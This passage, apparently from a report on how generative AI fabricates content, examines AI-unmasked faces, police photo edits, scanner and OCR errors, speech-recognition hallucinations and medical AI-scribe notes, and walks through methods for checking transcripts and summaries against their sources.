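Resch also cites the proof by Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues that perfect realism at least doubles the inherent uncertainty. That result concerns averages, so anyone objecting to a particular video needs evidence about that footage, such as a comparison of the processed frames with the originals.

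### The Minneapolis images

On January 7, 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. Within hours, social media users were asking AI tools to remove the agent's mask in stills from bystander video. The tools produced a realistic face, and a name soon circulated with it. *Computer, Enhance*, a newsletter article on the case, reports that at least two men with that name faced abuse or threats, one of them in another state. Neither was connected to the shooting. Journalists later identified the agent from court records.

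Accounts differ on where the name came from. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) cites NPR's reporting and attributes the name to a reverse image search with the generated face, while the newsletter describes its origin as unclear. Either way, the face made the accusation appear to have photographic support.

Cooper and Farid then tested how closely such faces match the real ones. They removed the lower half of each of 400 portraits, filled it in with commercial AI tools, and compared the results with the originals using ArcFace.

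| Faces compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Original and Gemini's version | 0.52 |
| Original and Grok's version (80 portraits only) | 0.51 |
| Original and ChatGPT's version | 0.34 |
| Celebrity lookalikes | 0.15 |
| Different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |

The generated faces were clearly worse matches than a second photograph of the same person, but much better than a stranger's face. Some of that similarity must come from the upper half of the face, which the tools had as input. The study didn't measure how well that half matched alone, so its results don't show whether the invented half improved the match or made it worse.

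The setting was also generous, because the researchers compared each result with the portrait it came from. In a more realistic test, they removed medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with official portraits. The average similarity was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. When ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. A user who generates several faces and picks the most convincing one cannot tell which is closest to the real face.

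A generated face can also cast doubt on a correct identification. After the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people shared AI-sharpened versions of a grainy picture of the suspect. According to Cooper and Farid, some users then questioned the suspect's identity because his mugshot didn't match these images. The newsletter reports that a county sheriff had posted one of them, and that his office called this an attempt to be helpful.

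### Police photographs tidied with AI

Police have altered their own photographs for harmless-sounding reasons. In September 2026, Auckland police posted a picture of a recovered bass guitar, described as a Fender worth NZ$4,299. The picture showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters mocked the valuation. The guitar was a real Fender, but AI software had put the wrong logo on it in the picture. A staff member had used the software because the original looked too blurry, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ.

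Police deleted the post and said the edit had broken their rules. The investigation did not depend on the picture, since officers had traced the bass by its serial number. The public noticed the error only because the logo contradicted the caption, and there might be no such contradiction to reveal a false digit on a number plate or a false badge on a jacket.

Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026) reports that the Saline County Sheriff's Office in the United States admitted using AI to "tidy" the background of a drug-seizure photograph. A generative tool can redraw the whole picture, including the evidence, even when it is used to edit only the background. Cropping the photograph or covering the area with a plain block is a safer way to hide part of it.

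### Enhanced images as leads

Police often use an image to find a suspect without showing it to a jury. The argument for allowing enhancement here is that officers can test a lead against phone records, witnesses or an alibi. A false lead then wastes some time, while a true one may solve a case that would otherwise go unsolved. The number-plate results support this argument, since software that reads 31% of plates instead of 2% will produce many more true leads.

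This depends on officers checking the lead. Resch's *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how the enhancement could be left out of the record. An officer sharpens the image of an unreadable plate, gets a number and finds the owner. The report then states that the officer saw the number in the footage. The defence can't challenge a step it doesn't know about, and a judge asked to approve a search can't weigh it. Investigators who already have a suspect may also read ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

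Resch writes for defence lawyers, and the plate scenario is hypothetical, but police have acted on weak leads from images before. Resch describes a man who was charged in 2019 after a face recognition search linked him to an incident in a New Jersey town he says he had never visited. According to a brief from the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, officers took no reliable step to confirm the lead. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The case did not involve generative enhancement, but an enhanced face would usually go through the same kind of search.

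Checking a lead from an enhanced face adds little if the check relies on the same information. A witness who has seen the enhanced face may remember it instead of the real one. A second officer who agrees that the suspect resembles the enhanced face adds no new evidence. Useful evidence comes from a separate source, such as a phone's location or footage from another camera.

Investigators who use enhancement should search with the original frame first and keep the full list of candidates. They can then search with several enhanced versions, treating anyone who appears only in those results as a weaker lead. But Topaz Labs, which makes the software used in *Puloka*, advised in March 2024 against using its video software for any forensic or legal purpose.

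## Checking transcripts and scanned text

A printed page or spoken sentence usually has one correct transcript, whereas a blurred face can fit many people, so transcription software is easier to test than most image restoration. It can still fill gaps from a prior, and a wrong number in clean type looks as trustworthy as a right one.

### The Xerox scanners

In July 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and got back a plan with different numbers. The copy gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it only 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, and the error was noticed only because the figures in such tables usually rise from row to row.

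Kriesel had switched off text recognition, and the machines used no neural network. His account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traces the fault to compression. To save a page in the JBIG2 format, software can take these steps:

1. Cut the page into small segments, such as single characters.
2. Group the segments that look alike.
3. Store one segment from each group.
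4. Rebuild the page by putting a copy of that segment wherever a member of the group stood.

If the method groups a small 6 with the 8s, the rebuilt page shows a crisp 8 instead. A lossless version also stores the difference between each original segment and its replacement, which restores the 6. Xerox's software seems to have skipped this step.

The rule that similar shapes are the same character acted as a hand-written prior. The false 8 was an intrinsic fabrication, since it contradicted what the scanner had recorded. But the scanner discarded those pixels, so a reader could find the error only by checking the paper original. Rescanning the page was not a reliable check, because one scanner model made the same errors every time, though another made different ones on each run.

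Xerox first recommended a higher quality setting, but Kriesel reproduced the fault at that setting too. Xerox then confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could change numbers in every compression mode, and hundreds of thousands of machines needed a patch. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving, although the fault was in how Xerox's software used the format.

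### Misreading and silent correction

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into editable text. Older programs such as Tesseract work mainly from the shapes of the characters. Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, also use the surrounding words. This helps them read faint print, but it can also make them replace an unusual word with one that is more common in that context.

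In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) separated this silent correction from misreading. They altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary web texts and printed the texts clearly, so the correct transcription was the altered text. If the page contains "prbolem", an output of "problem" is a silent correction, while "prbolen" is a misreading. The table gives their results for English words with scrambled letters. The last column is the product of the two before it.

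| System | Scrambled words with an error | Share of errors that restored the normal word | Scrambled words silently corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

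The paper presents the 59% for olmOCR as a share of all scrambled words, but olmOCR got fewer than 5% of those words wrong, so the 59% must be a share of the errors. Silent correction was therefore much rarer than the paper's wording suggests. Gemini-3-Flash made no silent corrections, so a strong language model doesn't have to cause them.

The alterations also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on untouched words from 0.4% to 2.9%. Telling the model to copy everything exactly cut the extra errors from scrambling roughly in half, but its error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

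In a separate test on single words, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of scrambled words to their normal form, but none of eight letters or more. It restored no words made of random letters, which have no normal form. A test for silent correction should therefore include short words with small changes.

Random letters can also show how much a system's accuracy depends on predictable text. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary English with meaningless strings. On the meaningless strings, the precision of DeepSeek-OCR's most compressed mode fell from 88% to 20%, and that of the much larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 99% to 57%. PaddleOCR-v5, which uses a traditional pipeline, fell only from 94% to 90%, so the letters were legible. Anyone reading serial numbers or product codes should run this test, because good results on ordinary prose are weak evidence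 of accuracy on such strings.

#### Old and damaged documents

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested OCR systems on 175 page images from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They measured character error rate, the number of character changes needed to correct the output divided by the number of characters in the true text. The vision-language model Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had a median rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for the traditional program docTR and 11.9% for Tesseract. But Qwen's mean rate was 11.2%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

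Some of the errors would mislead a historian. Vision-language models added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, often where the print was clear. Where the text was unreadable, most models produced plausible words, even when told to mark it as illegible. These words differed between models, which is good evidence that they came from the models' priors. The study gives examples of these errors but no rates.

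However, a plausible wrong word doesn't always come from the prior, so the source of an error is hard to tell from the transcript alone. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) measured how much the image raised the probability of each piece of a model's output on Ancient Greek pages. When olmOCR replaced the right word with another real word, the image had contributed less than it did when the model confused similar letters, but for Qwen3-VL-8B it had contributed more.

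In the same study, Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar books, was the most accurate system on Arabic print, with a median character error rate of 3.1%. The rate was 10.5% for the best vision-language model and 24.6% for Tesseract, which was not trained on similar books. An archive with enough transcribed pages of its own may do better with a specialised recogniser.

#### Text too small to read

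*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tested models on video frames of packaging, books and other household text, filmed by people walking backwards. Where the letters were 20 pixels high or less, 6.3% of the words in GPT-5's output did not appear in the reference transcripts, compared with 11.5% for o3, 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These figures are upper limits on fabrication because they include misread words. GPT-5 had an advantage because it drafted the reference transcripts, which people then corrected.

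GPT-5 returned nothing for 14.5% of these frames, and GPT-6 Astra for 7.4%. An evaluator should report the rate of blanks too, because a system can avoid fabrication by leaving out text it could have read.

### Speech recognition

The best-known study of fabrication in transcripts concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these, 38%, or roughly 50 transcripts, were harmful because they described violence, invented associations or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes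 that fabrication was more common in recordings with long pauses or little vocal activity. People with speech difficulties may pause more, so the errors could affect them most.

Later researchers tested this weakness directly with recordings that contain no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used different clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* and got a rate of 86.9% for the same model. They cut this to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Because the rate depends so much on the choice of clips, rates from different test sets can't be compared.

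Newer recognisers have the same fault. When *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested recognisers on noise, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The accuracy of general-purpose models that accept audio varies from clip to clip. Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly reported no speech in two silent clips in *MECAT* (2025), but for an unintelligible clip in *HalluAudio* (2026) it returned "She asked if I had seen the movie."

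Recognisers also fabricate text when transcribing real speech. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), people checked transcripts of company earnings calls and marked words that matched no sound in the recording. The seven recognisers tested fabricated text in 21% to 44% of 3,611 short clips. Whisper large-v2 had the highest rate, and Whisper large-v3 had 24%. These rates are far above what a user would normally see, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most.

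On average, a recogniser's ten most common fabricated phrases accounted for 55% of its fabrications, and all seven recognisers fabricated "thank you" and "okay". A filter that deleted such phrases could also delete real speech, because people do say "thank you" on earnings calls. The best detector for Whisper large-v3 found 59% of the clips with fabrications, and only 54% of its alarms were correct.

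Some services use a language model to correct transcripts. A model that doesn't receive the audio can't check the transcript against what was said, so it can only make the text more plausible. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) warns that this kind of correction can damage correct text, and that the overall error rate does not reveal the damage.

### Clear audio with changed words

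Generative methods for speech enhancement, the cleaning of noisy recordings, can insert or replace phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words, as *ArtiFree* (2025) describes. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes these linguistic errors from acoustic ones, which change details of the voice but leave the words intact. When the input is very poor, the output may be fluent gibberish, according to *Are These Even Words?* (2025).

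Listeners often can't detect a changed word. In the *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025), listeners preferred some generative systems to the best conventional one. But they rated overall quality without hearing a reference, so a natural-sounding wrong word would have lowered a system's rating only slightly. The organisers recommend also measuring whether the text is still correct.

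Researchers run a speech recogniser on the enhanced audio and compare its output with the correct text, or with a transcript of a clean recording. They can compare words, characters or phonemes. Levenshtein phoneme distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of phonemes into the other. Changing "fifteen" to "fifty" deletes only the final "n" sound, a distance of 1, so a small distance can still hide a serious error. The recogniser's prior may also correct a garbled word, which makes the enhancement look better than it is.

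When no clean recording exists, the enhancement model's confidence helps somewhat in finding errors. Yamauchi, Murata and Seki (2026), in *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement*, found that it correlated closely with reference-based scores and caught errors that ordinary quality scores missed. But this check would miss a fabrication the model was confident in, so anyone who transcribes enhanced audio should also transcribe the original, and go back to the original audio for any word that appears only in the enhanced version.

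### Four tests on one set of records

Suppose a housing association wants to digitise old cost sheets, along with recordings of the meetings at which its treasurer read them aloud. One sheet lists repairs of £412, £365 and £228 and gives the total as £1,015, but the correct total is £1,005. A faithful transcript must keep the treasurer's mistake.

**Silence and noise.** The association gives the OCR system blank and stained sheets, and gives the speech recogniser clips of an empty room, typing and music. The clips should vary in length, because Whisper's fabrication rate varies with clip length. Any text returned for these inputs is an error. If 300 clips produce no text, the true rate for clips like these is probably below 1%. The association should also insert ten seconds of room noise into the middle of real sentences and check that the transcript stays the same. It should include some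 clips of faint speech, because otherwise a system that returned nothing for every quiet clip would pass.

**Improbable content.** To test for silent correction, the association prints 200 sheets with wrong totals and 200 matching sheets with right ones. Suppose the system misreads four totals in each group and replaces another 12 of the wrong totals with the true sum. The misreading rate is then about 2% in both groups, and the silent correction rate is 6% among the wrong totals. At 100 words a sheet, those 12 corrections add only 0.06 percentage points to the word error rate on the wrong-total sheets. Someone can read the same sheets aloud to test the speech recogniser. Misspelt names and product codes belong in the test as well.

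In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), a model reading a rotated page reported a correct answer that the student had not written.

The association runs two differently built systems on every sheet, a traditional OCR program and a vision-language model, and a person checks the original wherever they disagree. Agreement is stronger evidence for some content than for other content. If both systems return £1,015, the total is very probably on the page, because no prior would make a particular wrong sum likely. But two speech recognisers that both return "thank you" after a long pause may share a tendency to insert that phrase in silences.

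Each word in the transcript should link to its moment in the recording or its position on the page, so that a reviewer can check a figure such as £1,015 in seconds. Software can then flag words placed where nobody is speaking, or a sentence too long to say in the time available. The links should come from a separate alignment program rather than from the model's attention. In Tang and Shin's tests, a model's attention peaked on the word it was producing only 33% to 41% of the time. An aligner may give even a fabricated word a time, so each link also needs a score for how well the sound matches the word.

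### Which image tests carry over

Comparing outputs with a reference works well here, because a careful person can usually write down exactly what a page or recording contains. The references need checking too, since annotators for Barański and colleagues often found errors in the transcripts supplied with the earnings calls, and 14% of the examples were partly inaudible.

A single score misleads for text as it does for images. Word error rate is

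(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference.

One wrong amount in a 2,000-word transcript adds 0.05 percentage points to the word error rate, the same as a missing "the". Evaluators should therefore count errors in names, numbers, dates and negations separately. They can also use conformal calibration to bound the number of these errors per document, although the guarantee holds only on average over documents.

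The data-consistency test can be used on a scanned page if the typeface is known, because software can render the transcript in that typeface and compare it with the scan. Speech has no such simple forward model. The same words sound different with every speaker, room and microphone, so a synthetic reading of a perfect transcript would not match the recording. Null-space maps and the pasting test also need a forward model, so they don't carry over to speech either. Alignment can be used instead, but it is a weaker test because it checks only whether a stretch of sound could be the word in the transcript.

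The basic limit on restoration still applies. If a bad telephone line makes "fifteen" and "fifty" sound identical and the rest of the conversation doesn't show which one the speaker said, the transcript should give both.

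## Checking summaries against their sources

A summary leaves out most of its source on purpose. *For the record*, a review of note-writing software in healthcare, points out that transcription needs fidelity to speech, whereas a clinical note also needs judgement about what to omit. There is no single correct summary to compare an output with, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence agrees with the source.

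Four kinds of error matter most:

- **An added fact** appears nowhere in the source, such as advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave. This closely resembles extrinsic fabrication in an image, because nothing in the source contradicts it. It is easier to find, though, since a reader can search the whole source and see that it isn't there.
- **A changed fact** contradicts the source, like an intrinsic fabrication. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, software recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.
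- **An overstated conclusion** keeps the finding but drops its limits. Images have no exact equivalent, but denoising comes close. Words like "may" and "in this trial" warn a reader to be careful, much as visible noise warns a radiologist.
- **A misleading omission** resembles an erased lesion. Since every summary omits things, an omission counts as an error only if the missing fact would change what the reader believes or does.

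### Notes of medical consultations

The most detailed count of these errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, in 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The study classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

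| Error | Number | Rate | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentence | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 | 19 |
| Omitted sentence | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 | 64 |

The paper emphasises that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% against 17%). But omissions were nine times as common, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. About 30% of the hallucinations reversed a clinically relevant fact, for instance by denying something the patient had said.

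The results depended heavily on the instructions. One set produced 4 major hallucinations in 25 notes, and a revised version produced 1. Telling the model to extract a list of facts before writing the note produced 25 major hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues revised their instructions and measured the results on the same consultations, so the best versions would probably do worse on new consultations. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which makes note-writing software.

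Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real appointments. During two months in 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the note. The doctors rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts. Of the rated drafts, 18% omitted something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. In 5.3%, at least one error posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

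The doctors rated notes from their own appointments without a transcript, typically about four hours later, so they may have missed errors that a comparison with the recording would have caught. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested. Editing data for 960 notes showed that doctors left 14.9% unchanged. If they left seriously flawed drafts unchanged at the same rate, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The real number could be lower, because doctors usually fix errors they notice, but an edited note can also still contain a serious error.

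A trial in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher than the clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With so few pairs, the accuracy difference could easily be due to chance.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes tests of 20 AI scribes that the province later approved. Each vendor ran its system on the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Nine systems invented information, such as "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's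 score, and a system could score zero on it and still be approved.

HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the responsible minister replied that these errors happened in testing, not in medical appointments. The errors did occur in testing, but that is little comfort because the same systems passed. Still, the figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The test used only two recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to hear could account for all twelve drug errors.

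Hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, published rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the rate per sentence in Asgari and colleagues' study. Their 191 faulty sentences could have affected up to 42% of the 450 notes, so an evaluator should check whether a rate is per sentence or per document.

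Tests in which a model answers without a source mostly measure what it learned in training, so they can't replace checking summaries against their sources. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, asked models for short biographies of little-known people, with and without the person's Wikipedia page. With the page, the answers improved, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The comparison measured whether an answer contained enough correct information, so it doesn't show how many false statements each model added.

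### Summaries of research

A summary can exaggerate a study without getting any single number wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- A result about particular participants became a claim about a whole category of people or things.
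- A result in the past tense became a general truth in the present tense.
- A description of a result became a recommendation.

The table shows how often the six newer models made at least one of these changes when summarising 100 medical abstracts. The researchers did not try the second request on two of the models.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
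| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw a broad conclusion, and nearly doubled the odds across the study. Lowering the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut those odds by 76%, but many chat services don't let users change it. For full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts had written for other doctors.

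These rates measure changes in wording, and many of the changes are harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a model changed a finding that coffee "did not" cause significantly more extra heartbeats to say that it "does not". Other changes could affect treatment. One abstract concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses and the time limit. The newest of these models dates from early 2025, so the table is a weak guide to current ones, but anyone can repeat the comparison on a new model.

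### A frog in a police report

Police forces have begun using similar software to draft reports from body-camera recordings. In Heber City, Utah, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. In FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant says the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The story spread nationally in January 2026, when Axios covered it in *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

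The details are uncertain. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) says that Heber City's police chief told a similar story in October 2025, about a report from the West Jordan police. In that version, the film was something like *Harry Potter*, and a magic book also granted wishes. There may have been two incidents, or one story that changed in the retelling.

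In either version, the words probably were in the recording, and the software mistakenly treated a film as part of the incident. Comparing the report with a bare transcript might not reveal this, because the transcript would mention the frog too. The checker also has to know who was speaking. The same problem occurs in medicine, where one of the drafts that Taylor and colleagues studied listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

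A reader can reject the frog without checking the recording, but would have no reason to check a false detail that fit the rest of the report. If the television had been showing a crime drama, for example, the report might have said that a bystander saw the suspect with a knife. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes both kinds of error at a Dutch-language clinic. The software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), which is obviously wrong. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after the patient had described their cancer, and another doctor could mistake that for a real instruction.

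Memory is a poor check on plausible details. An Oklahoma City police sergeant told Fortune (2024) that an AI draft was "100% accurate", although he didn't remember hearing a colleague mention the colour of a car, which the draft included. The detail may well have been right, since a microphone can pick up what an officer misses, but he could confirm it only by checking the recording.

Axon's Draft One, one of the products Heber City tried, has an optional setting that inserts obvious errors, which officers must correct before continuing. The sheriff's office in nearby Summit County considered this setting essential. With it on, the software saved too little time to be worth the cost, and the office dropped it after a trial, according to The Park Record.

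Correcting an obvious error shows that an officer has read the draft, but not that they have compared it with the recording. A better test would insert a plausible error, such as the wrong colour of car, and remove it automatically if the officer missed it. The share of these errors that officers caught would roughly indicate what share of real errors they catch.

### A claim check, step by step

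A claim check compares a summary with its source one statement at a time. Suppose the record of a consultation contains these seven passages:

1. The patient has felt dizzy on standing for two weeks.
2. The dizziness began three days after her dose of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, rose from 5 mg to 10 mg.
3. She fell on Tuesday but did not hit her head.
4. Her sister takes warfarin, a blood thinner.
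5. Penicillin once gave her a rash.
6. The doctor thinks the higher dose might be the cause.
7. She will go back to 5 mg and return in two weeks.

The software's summary reads: "Dizzy on standing for two weeks, caused by ramipril. No falls. Takes warfarin. Chest clear. Reduce ramipril to 5 mg. Review in two weeks."

The checker should split the summary into statements that each make sense alone, replacing pronouns with names and keeping every "not", "might" and "if". The summary's first sentence becomes two statements, one about the symptom and one about its cause.

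**Find the supporting passage.** The checker looks in the original record, not in another summary, and notes who each passage is about.

The checker marks each statement in the summary as supported if a passage in the source establishes all of it, contradicted if a passage rules it out, and absent if the source does neither.

| Statement | Nearest passage | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has been dizzy on standing for two weeks | 1 | Supported |
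| Ramipril caused the dizziness | 6, which says only "might" | Absent |
| The patient has had no falls | 3 | Contradicted |
| The patient takes warfarin | 4, which is about her sister | Absent |
| The patient's chest is clear | None | Absent |
| The patient should reduce ramipril to 5 mg | 7 | Supported |
| The patient should return in two weeks | 7 | Supported |

Only three of the seven statements are supported. The "absent" mark covers very different errors, so the checker should add a note to each. One statement overstates the doctor's suspicion of ramipril, while another describes the patient's chest, which the record never mentions.

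The checker now **works backwards from the source**, asking for each of the seven passages whether leaving it out could change what the next reader does. The penicillin rash is the most serious omission, because another doctor might prescribe penicillin. The timing in passage 2 also matters, since it is the main reason to suspect the drug. The summary can safely leave out the sister's warfarin.

Because people may disagree about what is important, it helps to list the facts that every summary must keep, such as allergies, falls and changes of medication, before anyone sees the software's version. Otherwise, if the summary is fluent, its selection of facts can seem natural.

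Finally, the checker should reread the summary as a whole, because true statements can mislead when combined. In "Her ramipril dose went up. She fell on Tuesday," both sentences are accurate, but together they suggest a connection that the doctor never made.

### How well software can do the checking

Checking every statement by hand takes too long for routine use, so developers automate it. Some use a large language model to score how well the source supports each statement. Others use an entailment model, a much smaller network trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

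Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model matched or beat large language models at checking biographies. It used about a thirtieth of the computing that one of those models, gpt-oss-20b, needed for a single pass. Larger language models were not reliably better checkers than smaller ones. Asking the language models for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and combining several answers helped. Asking them to reason step by step or highlight their evidence made no consistent difference.

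The checkers were much worse at catching plausible errors. The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true statements with false ones that a language model had written to resemble its own mistakes. The checkers often failed to tell these from true statements, and the share of fully correct outputs fell sharply. The planted errors may be harder to catch than typical ones, because the researchers kept only those that the model rated as ones it might have produced. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, labelled which statements were true. The researchers compared its labels with people's judgements, but if both models miss the same errors, a checker could still look better than it is.

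A checker that compares a statement with one source sentence at a time can miss support that is spread over two. One that relies too much on matching words may accept "the patient takes warfarin" just because "takes warfarin" appears in the source. Checking only the statements in a summary cannot reveal what the summary omits.

As with detectors for images, most alarms will be false when errors are rare. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, as in Asgari and colleagues' study, and a checker catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about one alarm in five will be right. Reviewing the flagged sentences is still much faster than reviewing every sentence, but reviewers may get used to false alarms and start dismissing them.

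### Dropping doubtful statements

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turn a checker's scores into a guarantee by removing statements until a chosen error rate holds. It is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a bound from errors in past cases. For summaries, it would work like this:

1. Collect past summaries, split them into statements and have people mark which are supported.
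2. Have the checker score every statement.
3. For each summary, find its safe cut-off, the lowest score above which every statement is supported.
4. Sort the safe cut-offs. For 99 summaries and a 10% failure rate, take the 90th smallest.
5. In each new summary, keep only the statements that score above this cut-off.

If the new summaries resemble the old ones, at least 90% of them will contain no unsupported statement. As with the bounds for images, this guarantee holds only on average.

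Suppose the checker gives the three supported statements in the invented note scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93, and the highest-scoring error, "takes warfarin", a score of 0.88. A cut-off of 0.90 leaves exactly the three correct statements. A cut-off of 0.95 also removes a correct one, and a cut-off of 0.99 removes everything, which counts as a success because an empty summary contains no errors. None of these cut-offs restores the penicillin rash. Removing "no falls" deletes a false statement, but the summary still doesn't mention that she fell.

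Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers, using 50 questions from each of three collections. For biographies written from memory, removing around half the statements raised the share of answers with no false statement from under a third to about 80%. For general questions, removing a quarter of the statements raised it by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth. These results show that the proportion of statements removed depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the scores identify its errors. They can't be used to predict the proportion for summaries, where the model is given the source.

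Chen and colleagues supplied reference texts, but the method still often returned empty or nearly empty answers when they set a strict target. The guarantee also failed when the calibration data didn't match the new cases. For example, with a cut-off based on statements from GPT-4, another model's answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Adding planted errors to the calibration data brought the results back to the target when the test answers also contained planted errors, but it left many more answers empty.

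A hospital would need to recalibrate after changing its summarising model. A stricter cut-off does not fix a bad checker, as *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also concludes. If false statements score as high as true ones, raising the cut-off removes both.

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to omissions. It builds each summary from sentences copied from the source and sets the cut-off for inclusion so that the summary usually keeps a chosen share of the important ones. Copying prevents added facts. People must first mark the important sentences in the calibration documents, however, and summaries that always leave out the allergy could still meet a guarantee to keep 90% of the important sentences.

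### Changing one fact in the source

A claim check can show that a summary matches its source, but not whether the system used the source or guessed correctly. Most follow-up appointments are at ordinary intervals, so a system that writes "two weeks" could be right by luck. To find out which, the evaluator can run a counterfactual test by changing one fact in the source to something unusual, summarising the new version and checking whether the summary changes too.

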